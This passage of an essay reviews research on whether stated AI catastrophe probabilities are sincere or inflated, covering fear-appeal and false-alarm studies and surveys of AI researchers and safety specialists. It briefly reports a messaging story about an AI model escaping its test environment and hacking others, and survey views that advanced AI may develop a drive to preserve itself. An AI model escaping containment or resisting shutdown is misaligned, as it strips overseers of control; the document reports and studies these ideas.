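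The figures themselves are less secure. Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz objected in 2016 that some questions were ambiguous, and that having done something once is very different from doing it regularly. They asked German psychologists more precise questions and estimated that the practices were much less common. The comparison between the two groups also shows only that more people confessed under the serum, because the researchers had no record of what anyone had actually done.

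Other tests of the serum have given mixed results. Morgan Frank and colleagues (2017) used it in large online experiments where they knew from the laws of chance how honest answers should be distributed. The serum brought people's reports closer to that distribution. But in a preregistered 2022 replication, Philipp Schoenegger and Steven Verheyen found no significant difference between people who answered under the serum and people who were paid only for taking part.

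Researchers could use the Bayesian truth serum to ask people whether their probability of an AI catastrophe is below 1%, between 1% and 10%, or higher. A small donation would be a weak incentive for someone who thinks that reporting a higher number might help prevent the catastrophe. The scoring method would also fail if everyone in a group exaggerated in the same way and expected the others to do so, because the inflated answer could then be the surprisingly common one, which the method rewards. If the engineer has already convinced herself that the probability is 25%, she will be answering honestly when she gives that figure, and will deserve the payment.

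## Experiments on whether a risk figure changes effort

The engineer's colleague believes the dam has a 25% chance of failing but tells the council 40%, expecting the higher number to get it repaired. If the number has no effect, she has misled the council for nothing. Experimenters have tested whether stated risks motivate people, both when people set expectations for themselves and when they hear a warning from someone else. Much of this research measured only people's stated intentions, which are easier to change than their behavior.

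### The odds at which people try hardest

Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, proposed that people try hardest when they think they have an even chance of success. In his model, motivation is the product of how much a person cares about achievement, their estimated probability of success, p, and how attractive success is. He assumed that people take more pride in harder tasks, so he set the attractiveness of success at 1 − p. For any one person, motivation is then proportional to p(1 − p).

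| Chance of success (p) | Attractiveness of success (1 − p) | Motivation, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

If this model applied to preventing a disaster, someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of survival and someone who gives it 90% would be equally unmotivated. Both would work harder if they believed the chance was 50%, so the pessimist would have to become less alarmed and the optimist more alarmed. The model also implies that hopeful people cope better with early defeats. After a failure, someone who started at 80% should try harder because their estimate falls towards 50%, while someone who started at 30% should slacken because theirs falls further below it.

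Atkinson tested the model on female college students, who worked at two 20-minute tasks for a small cash prize. He varied their stated odds of winning, and they performed better at middling odds than at very long or very short ones. But the students with the strongest desire to achieve did best when their chance was about one in three rather than one in two. Atkinson suggested that people with a strong desire to achieve overestimate their odds, so that one in three feels like one in two. This is plausible, but it lets the theory fit a peak at almost any odds.

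Later research on goals gave less support to Atkinson's curve. Mento, Steel and Karren cite a count in which 84% of laboratory and field studies supported the claim that harder goals lead to better performance. People are least likely to reach the hardest goals, so effort seems to keep rising where the curve falls. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed this line of research, found that performance levelled off only when people reached the limit of their ability or stopped caring about the goal. Among people with the same goal, however, the more confident did better. Atkinson's single p had combined how hard a target is with how confident a person is of reaching it, and each of these seems to raise effort separately.

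His assumption about pride also fits a shuffleboard game better than a catastrophe. Someone who wants to prevent extinction should value success just as much when it is likely as when it is unlikely. They care how much their own work would change the odds, and a risk figure doesn't measure that. The engineer puts the overall risk to the dam at 12% and her colleague at 25%, but both think repairs would cut the risk from 30% to 5%. A petition that makes repairs ten points more likely is therefore worth the same to both of them.

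### Confidence as a remedy for weak will

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) attribute the value of confidence to weak willpower. In their model, a person plans to work tomorrow for a reward that comes later if the work succeeds. When tomorrow comes, the effort is immediate but the reward is still distant, so the person gives the reward too little weight.

Suppose the work takes 30 units of effort and success is worth 100. A person planning ahead thinks it worthwhile if the chance of success is above 30%. But on the day itself they value the reward at only 60, so they will start only if they think the chance is above 50%. If the true chance is 40%, they won't start, though they had good reason to. Falsely believing the chance is 55% would get them to start, for an average gain of 10 units. But if the true chance is only 20%, the same belief makes them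 waste effort, for an average loss of 10. Someone with perfect willpower would still value the reward at 100 on the day, so false confidence could only hurt them.

Bénabou and Tirole also describe a drawback that advocates of positive thinking tend to miss. People who habitually forget bad news usually suspect that they do. If good and bad news are equally common and a man forgets half of the bad, he should be only two-thirds confident that the news was good when he can recall nothing bad about his prospects. He may then give up even when his prospects are excellent. Bénabou and Tirole compare him to a ruler whose entourage is afraid to bring him bad news.

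They conclude that self-deception can help people with weak willpower who face very difficult tasks, but does harm when the tasks are only moderately hard and willpower is stronger. People can also keep deceiving themselves out of habit when honesty would serve them better. All this is theory, without any measurement of effort. The closest experiment to Soares's false fifteen-year deadline is probably one from 2002, in which Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch paid students to proofread three texts. Students with evenly spaced deadlines found more errors than students with a single deadline at the end. But those deadlines were real, and missing one cost money.

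### Expecting the worst

Some people seem to work well because they expect to fail, a pattern psychologists call defensive pessimism. For example, a student with excellent grades predicts before every exam that she will do badly, worries about everything that could go wrong, and then does as well as her confident classmates.

In 1986 Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor tested what happens when someone interferes with this habit. Before a set of puzzles, they told some students that people with such good grades should expect to do well. Defensive pessimists who heard this did worse than those who did not. In a later experiment, Stacie Spencer and Norem had people throw darts after different mental exercises. Defensive pessimists threw best after imagining what might go wrong and how they would recover, while optimists did best after relaxing.

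These experiments measured performance, which makes them more useful than surveys of how people say they cope. But the researchers couldn't assign anyone to be a pessimist, so the results don't show that an optimist would gain by becoming one. It is also doubtful that the low expectation itself improved performance. The dart-throwers benefited from rehearsing particular mistakes, and someone can plan for a dam failure in detail while giving it a probability of 12%. An encouraging figure that helps one listener may hinder another, so a single number may not motivate everybody.

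### What optimism adds

Most people think that overestimating your chances of success helps you work harder. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, told volunteers about characters such as Jane, who had just invested in a new business, and asked what Jane should believe about her chances. If she needed motivation to work hard, volunteers wanted her to believe a figure about 8 percentage points above the true one. When volunteers estimated the true chance themselves, they recommended adding about 13 points. But if she had important decisions to make, such as how to plan her other finances, they recommended a figure not significantly different from the truth.

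Advising people to be optimistic makes sense if optimism improves performance, so the researchers tested whether it does. They gave people a practice test and then false feedback, which led some to expect a high score on the real test and others a low one. Separate volunteers, who knew how the experiment worked, could win prizes for predicting the results.

| Task | Actual scores, high v low expectations | Predicted scores, high v low expectations |
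|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages from photographs | 42.7% v 39.4% | 60.7% v 46.5% |
| Mathematics | 45.3% v 44.0% | 67.3% v 54.9% |
| Finding Waldo in 12 crowded pictures | 5.6 v 5.3 found | 8.1 v 6.1 found |

None of the differences in actual scores was statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the mathematics test in person at Berkeley, the optimists scored 54.4% and the others 54.0%, although observers had predicted a gap of 29 points.

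Optimism did increase effort in the picture search, where people could give up whenever they liked. The optimists searched about 20% longer than the others (15.0 minutes on average, against 12.4) and found about 5% more Waldos. The observers had predicted little difference in time and a large difference in success.

Those extra minutes give some support to someone who wants a hopeful figure for their own morale. Spending 20% more time might matter a great deal over years of work on a hard problem. But these tasks took less than an hour, and nobody knows whether the effect would last through months of bad news. The volunteers' advice to Jane also assumes that she can use one number for motivation and another for decisions. That doesn't work for a published p(doom), because the people it encourages and the people who use it to set budgets read the same figure.

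### Frightening other people

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied frightening messages, mostly about health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with others who received a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who got the frightening message ended up further in the recommended direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

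The effect was larger when people were told that the danger was severe and that they were personally at risk. It was also larger when the recommended action was a single act, such as getting a vaccination, rather than a habit. Messages worked better if they included a statement that people could take the action or that it would protect them, but messages without such a statement still helped on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear generally backfired, although it did in some individual samples.

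The average combines very different outcomes. Researchers usually measured intentions by asking people whether they agreed with statements like "I plan to". They often measured behaviour by asking people what they had done, and only sometimes by checking medical records. Tannenbaum and colleagues also analysed the outcomes separately and found consistent results, so fear does seem to affect behaviour, at least for dangers that people can reduce by themselves. This may not apply to AI, because individuals can't protect themselves from it as they can from a disease by getting vaccinated.

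In a classic 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus. The more frightening version made students more likely to say that they wanted an injection, but no more likely to get one. Some students also received a campus map showing the health centre and were asked to plan when to go. About 28% of them got the injection, compared with 3% of those who read a frightening booklet without the map and planning request. Students who were asked to plan but received no frightening material didn't go, so some fear was necessary, although increasing it beyond a certain point had no further effect.

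The meta-analysis had similar results, although only 21 of its samples compared three or more levels of fear. The most frightening messages did no worse than moderate ones, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found only partial support for the idea that they do better. This counts against the approach of the engineer's colleague, who hopes that 40% will move her listeners much more than 25% when they already know that a dam might collapse on them.

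People may give little weight to the probability of something they dread. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked how much people would pay to avoid a chance of a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. When the possible loss was $20 in cash, the median answers were $1 and $18. The payments were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that even a large change in the stated probability may have little effect on someone who is picturing a disaster. Exaggeration should work better on officials who apply a fixed threshold, such as the councillors who ignore any risk below a third.

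The engineer's two honest forecasts, one with repairs and one without, already include the sort of advice that strengthens a warning, which "40%" alone omits.

### Hope and despair about the climate

Both discouraging and optimistic messages about climate change can reduce people's motivation to act. In 2017, Erika Salomon and colleagues found that people who read that individuals could do little about climate change reported weaker intentions to save energy. In 2016, Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding showed Americans different messages about global carbon emissions. Those who read that emissions were slowing felt less distressed, saw less risk and were less motivated to act than those who read a pessimistic message.

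These results are compatible because hope that the problem is going away gives people a reason to relax, while hope that their own action will help gives them a reason to act. A forecaster who lowers a risk figure to raise morale can't control which kind of hope readers take from it.

Both experiments asked people about their motives. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and a large international team reported a test that also measured work. They tried 11 short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Afterwards, participants could have real trees planted by doing the tedious task of searching pages of numbers for those that fitted a rule. A gloomy message meant to provoke negative emotions did best at getting people to say they would share information about climate change, raising this by about 12%. But none of the interventions increased the number of trees planted,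 and several, including the gloomy message, reduced it. Tiredness may explain some of that drop, but it is hard to find any sign here that alarm increased effort.

### Messages about AI

Experiments with messages about AI have varied the tone or the subject, but apparently not the stated probability. Nobody seems to have told some people the risk is 10% and others 40%, then counted how many in each group wrote to their representatives.

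In one experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about AI catastrophe raised perceptions of the risk more than a hopeful one did. The hopeful message increased support for regulation more, partly because it made people think regulation would work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in development. So the most alarming tone doesn't necessarily win the most support, and the best choice depends on the policy.

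In experiments reported in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms. This is evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public, though it is harder for a government to pay to reduce several dangers at once than for people to worry about them.

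Campaigners who want public support have reached mixed conclusions about mentioning extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the theme that performed worst. They recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages as they heard them. The most persuasive story began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and mentioned catastrophe only at the end. On this evidence, it may be acceptable to end a message with extinction, even if it is a poor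 way to begin. Persuasion professionals ran both tests, which measured reactions to messages rather than what people did afterwards.

Comparisons can also provoke resistance. In 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* quotes survey respondents who objected that war and pandemics were far bigger problems. Some of them might have supported action on AI if agreeing with the statement hadn't meant ranking AI so high.

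*Effective AI Outreach* reports a smaller study, a pilot in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures may overstate the change, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer its author hopes for.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an evening event at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. With brackets that wide, a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by a whole bracket. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Respondents had chosen to attend and knew that the organisers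 would compare their answers, and there was no comparison group. The survey didn't follow up on whether anyone did anything about the risk.

### What false alarms cost

Weather warnings offer the best evidence on what happens after false alarms, because forecasters issue thousands of warnings and people's lives depend on the response. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12–29% more deaths. They controlled for differences such as storm strength, but they couldn't assign false alarms at random and didn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

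The evidence from hurricanes is more reassuring. In 1996 officials in South Carolina ordered an evacuation for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the area, and another for Hurricane Fran less than two months later. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether residents left for Fran. People could follow the storm's path themselves, and many thought leaving had been reasonable even though the storm went elsewhere.

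In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn varied the rate of false alarms. Participants played a road official who had to decide each night whether to pay for salt treatment or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. They received a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, which recommended salt too readily for some groups. Lowering the false-alarm rate slightly did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Groups with very high or very low rates made worse decisions than groups with moderate rates. The very low rates led to worse decisions because the computer failed to recommend salt on some nights when the roads froze. People followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were also given the probability of freezing.

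If this is typical, it was too harsh to assume in the earlier calculation that people ignore a forecaster altogether after one exaggeration. An occasional false alarm reduces trust somewhat, and people forgive it if they can see why someone gave the warning. A discovered lie is probably worse. In a 2006 experiment, Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people repeatedly decide whether to hand money to a partner who could keep it or return a share, and measured trust by whether they handed it over. After a partner behaved selfishly for a few rounds, a run of fair behaviour restored trust. If the partner had also lied about what they would do, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology. An expert who honestly warned of a 25% risk can therefore recover from a quiet decade more easily than one who gave the same warning but whose private notes say 12%.

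### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Some people exaggerate their certainty because they fear that nobody will listen to a range. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. They showed 5,780 people, some of them readers of the BBC News website, facts such as unemployment figures with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure and hardly affected trust in its source. Vague wording, such as saying that the true number could be higher or lower, reduced trust more.

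In a 2019 study by Lauren Howe and colleagues, Americans trusted scientists more when their predictions of sea-level rise included a best and worst case along with a best guess. The advantage disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges could make matters worse in ways they couldn't predict. Ord's warning that his figures could be three times too high or too low resembles the range, while Hinton's "wild guess" is closer to vague wording. Extinction from AI may well have effects that no range can cover, so an honest forecaster can't always state the uncertainty in the way people trust most.

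Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 forecasts with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty sometimes raised support for policies based on the forecasts, but when the projections later changed, the benefit shrank and trust in science could fall. The experiments measured opinion, and nobody has tested whether these changes led people to take fewer precautions.

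In a 2020 review of experiments on scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that technical uncertainty, such as an error range, often did no harm or even helped, while reports that experts disagreed tended to lower belief and trust. Readers of p(doom) figures mostly see expert disagreement, since one well-known researcher may say 80% while another thinks the idea is barely worth discussing.

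## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

In January 2024 newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. A survey can exaggerate a profession's fears even if every respondent is sincere, because worried people may be keener to reply or a question may invite high answers. Estimates given for effect would also raise the results, and nobody could tell from the averages alone which of these causes was responsible.

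### Four questions about catastrophe

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and offered most of them $50 to take part. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 2,778 replied, or 15% of those with working addresses. Nearly all of them estimated the chance that AI able to do every task better than humans would have an "extremely bad" long-run impact, with human extinction as the example. Each also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

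| What respondents gave a probability for | Number asked | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| The long-run impact of AI that surpasses humans is extremely bad | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% | 38% |

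Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. But the people asked about loss of control gave a higher mean estimate than those asked about AI advances in general, and their median was twice as high. Chance is an unlikely explanation with groups this large, and AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2022. Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to picture, which may explain the higher estimates.

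The two groups' answers differed less than the doubled median suggests. In one group, 51% answered 10% or more, compared with 47% in the other. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

Respondents averaged 9% on the question about long-run impact, the lowest mean, and about 16.6% across the three questions about extinction or disempowerment. Yet the long-run question covered at least as many kinds of disaster, and its premise was that the AI would exist. The format probably explains much of the gap. People had to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so a high figure for disaster left less for the others. Someone who wanted to raise the alarm could have given a high figure both times.

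The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety. If many researchers had been using the survey to add to the alarm, we might have expected the mean to rise. This is weak evidence, because AI Impacts invited people from four more venues in 2023.

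AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ*, a note on the survey's methods, still described the results as "coming soon", and they don't seem to have appeared since. The best-known figures on AI researchers' beliefs are therefore three years old, and we can learn little from them about how recent progress has changed researchers' minds.

### Who replied

About 15% of the people invited responded, and those who didn't could in principle hold very different views. AI Impacts tried to prevent a skewed sample by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction.

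The best evidence that alarmed respondents did not produce the 5% median comes from those who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. People who have thought so little about a danger are unlikely to exaggerate it.

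Such a person may not have a definite probability in mind either, and may say 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, some college graduates saw the odds of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before estimating the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

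AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would type 5%. It adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures, even though we would expect them to have come across other rare dangers. These are good reasons to think that most respondents did not mean one in a million, but weaker reasons to prefer 5% to 2%.

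In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a quick way to explain why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands invited did so, but two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research. They mentioned campaigns to slow AI down, and long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Neither misstated a probability, but refusing to answer can also change an average. If people with such objections tend to have low estimates, their absence makes the published figures too high.

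Selection and wording can have a far larger effect when combined. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event whose organisers adapted the first of AI Impacts' extinction questions. Their self-selected audience gave a mean of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. Respondents at the event picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which moves the question towards a conditional forecast. A threefold difference can therefore arise without anyone exaggerating.

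### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

AI researchers seem much less worried about extinction when nobody mentions it first. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 of them an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and instructions. The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11%. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%, so these answers may be less representative than those in its own survey.

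Karanam presents the result as a corrective to headlines about extinction. The result shows that few researchers think of extinction first, but it doesn't contradict the 5% median, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about the fraud and fake news they see every day.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also avoided asking for probabilities. Respondents instead rated their agreement with statements such as "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives". Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the AI conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Field also invited safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge and about 20 LinkedIn connections.

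Answers to Field's survey formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a misbehaving system. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first view was more common among people who knew little about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The survey doesn't show whether learning these ideas makes people worry or worried people are more likely to learn them, but its results could explain wide disagreement without insincerity.

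Agreement scales can also be ambiguous. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated", so at least a fifth agreed with both. These answers are consistent, because a risk can be overstated in the press and still deserve attention. But respondents who called the risks overstated may have meant that other people are mistaken, and Field did not ask whether they suspected those people of deliberately exaggerating.

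Results from other surveys are similarly mixed. Grace and Sandkühler's team mention a 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers in which the median estimate was a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but one respondent could have taken "plausibly" to mean a 1% chance and another a 30% chance.

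Opinion about policy may have changed more recently. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. More than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). The questions differ, and people may want slower AI development because they worry about jobs or misinformation, so we can't infer how much researchers' estimates of extinction risk have risen.

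### People who work on the danger

Safety specialists give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading people in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in 2023, to 95%.

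We would expect a gap like this even if nobody exaggerated, because people rarely devote their careers to a danger they think negligible. Respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans as we know them were left.

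When the organisers published the results on a forum, a commenter complained of an echo chamber, saying that they had invited people partly for holding certain ideas, given them memos by prominent supporters of those ideas, and then reported their agreement as a finding about the field's leaders. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The disagreement was mainly about the survey's findings on priorities, because the memos argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. The memos are less likely to have changed anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

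Another commenter named groups that the summit might have left out, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, and MIRI, the nonprofit that Soares later led. More academics would probably have lowered the median, while more people from MIRI would have raised it.

A few invitations can change a survey's average, as an earlier survey shows. In 2021 a MIRI researcher emailed about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The 44 who replied gave a median of 30% and a mean of about 40%. The five who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80%, and without them the mean would have been about 35%.

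Around the same time, another team surveyed 75 people from similar organisations and got a median estimate of only 10% and a mean of 23%. Its question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made the figures higher. Only one of its respondents named MIRI as an employer. The team also gave respondents a list of probabilities to choose from, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

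### Looking for answers given for effect

None of these surveys tested whether respondents stated the probabilities they believed, and no other survey of AI risk seems to have done so. The published results contain only indirect clues, each with a more ordinary explanation.

AI Impacts told respondents that it would anonymise the results, which removes most of the personal reasons to misstate a figure. Respondents could still hope to influence the average, but one person in 1,321 who says 50% instead of 2% raises the mean by less than 0.04 percentage points, so exaggerating would achieve little. Some may have exaggerated anyway, because people in the experiments on party politics flattered their own side without any reward.

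People who give their names often state figures above the anonymous median of 5%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger's public figure was almost the same. But people who speak publicly about extinction are mostly those who worry about it, so we would need anonymous and public estimates from the same people to learn whether publicity changes the numbers.

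The 2021 survey seemed to suggest that people give lower risk estimates in public. Its answers, published without names, were higher than most in a collection of about 15 earlier estimates, many of them given publicly. One commenter suspected that specialists play down their estimates in public to avoid seeming weird. Twice, after talking to people likely to be put off by high figures, this commenter noticed having unintentionally given lower probabilities than usual for transformative AI within ten years.

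The commenter admitted that a number changed with the audience, but the number was an estimate of when AI would arrive, not whether it would cause a catastrophe, and the change was a slip in conversation. In an earlier survey, the same person felt uneasy about giving much higher figures than respected colleagues would, but gave them anyway. Another commenter pointed out that previous anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than this one, so anonymity can't be the whole explanation. The MIRI researcher also knew who had given which answer, so respondents may have felt some pressure to agree with a colleague known to be worried.

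Clusters at round numbers are even weaker evidence about whether people believe the estimates they give. At the 2026 summit, the most common answers were between 20% and 29%, with another cluster at 50% and above. Someone whose honest estimate is roughly 22% will say 20% or 25%, and someone inventing a figure would probably choose a round one too. A cluster would be more suspicious if it lay just above a number known to make people act. The engineer's councillors ignore any risk below a third, so a run of 35% estimates from dam inspectors should arouse suspicion. Nobody has identified such a threshold for AI.

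Respondents gave a higher figure for loss of control than for all AI disasters together, which looks like an ordinary error of judgement. The difference isn't a sign of exaggeration, because a person trying to cause alarm would have no reason to be more alarming on one question than on the other.

A surveyor could test for estimates given for effect by applying the audience test to two random groups. The surveyor would tell one group that its answers were going to legislators, and the other that only researchers studying human judgement would see them. Both would answer the same conditional question, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments do nothing new. If one in ten people in the first group believed the risk was 2% but said 50%, the group's mean would be 4.8 percentage points higher than if they had reported their beliefs. If answers varied as much as they did in 2023, a survey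 would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. AI Impacts had enough respondents for such a test, but the summit's organisers did not. Surveyors could also try the Bayesian truth serum.

### Ten people in a hundred

Even without such a test, we can calculate how much a few false answers would distort the results. Suppose 100 people reply, and ten who believe the risk is 2% say 50%. Each adds 48 points to the total, so the mean rises by 10 × 48 ÷ 100 = 4.8 points. The median rises to what used to be the 60th percentile, because ten people have moved from the lower half of the answers to the upper half.

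Forecasters sometimes combine estimates by pooling odds. They convert each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and take the geometric mean, which for 100 people is the hundredth root of the product of their odds. Someone who believes 2% (odds of 1 to 49) but answers 50% (odds of 1 to 1) multiplies their own odds by 49. Ten such answers multiply the pooled odds by 49^(10/100), or about 1.48.

| What ten of the 100 believe and say | Change in mean | New median | Pooled odds multiplied by |
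|---|---|---|---|
| Believe 2%, say 50% | +4.8 points | Old 60th percentile | 1.48 |
| Believe 2%, say 99% | +9.7 points | Old 60th percentile | 2.34 |
| Believe 20%, say 1% | −1.9 points | Old 40th percentile | 0.73 |
| Believe 20%, say 0.0001% | −2.0 points | Old 40th percentile | 0.29 |

The medians in the table assume that the false answers cross the middle of the group and go well past it.

The mean is easier to inflate than to deflate because nobody can give an estimate below zero. The imbalance shrinks as beliefs approach 50%. A person whose belief matches the researchers' median of 5% can overstate it by up to 95 percentage points but understate it by only 5. At the summit's median of 25%, the limits are 75 and 25 points.

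Pooled odds have almost the opposite weakness, because an answer of "one in a million" lowers them a lot while barely affecting the mean. Raising them as much would take an answer like 99.9999%, which sounds absurd. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled odds zero. AI Impacts received answers from 0% to 100%, so anyone pooling them this way would have to adjust the extreme ones first, and the result would depend on the adjustment.

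The median limits any one respondent's influence, since an answer of 99% raises it no more than an answer of 50%. But a small number of respondents can still move it when answers cluster. On AI Impacts' first extinction question, the median was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. If another 4% of respondents had raised their answers to 10%, the median would have doubled. This would not have required large exaggerations, since some of them may have been choosing between 5% and 10% anyway.

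A mean of 16.2% with a median of 5% doesn't show that some respondents exaggerated. If 80 of every 100 respondents sincerely believed the risk was 5% and the other 20 sincerely believed it was 61%, their answers would produce the same mean and median. Field's two clusters make a sincere split like this quite plausible, though it would probably be less neat.

### Borrowed figures

A false estimate can also enter a survey through people who believe it. Suppose a well-known researcher believes the risk is 2% but says 10% to get attention. Thirty of the 100 respondents have no firm view and adopt whatever figure the researcher gives. The mean is then 2.4 points higher than if the researcher had said 2%. Rewarding respondents for honesty would not reveal the problem, because all thirty believe the figure they report.

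Copying makes a survey's average less reliable even when the original figure is honest. Averaging many guesses works well when their errors are independent, because the high and low ones tend to cancel, but errors that people share stay in the average. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of just 0.1, the average of 1,321 answers is only about as precise as the average of ten independent ones.

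Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. More reasoning barely changed the estimates. Developers train these models on much of the same text, so their answers are probably closer to one repeated opinion than to 241 separate judgements. Researchers who consult a chatbot before answering a survey may bring that opinion into the results.

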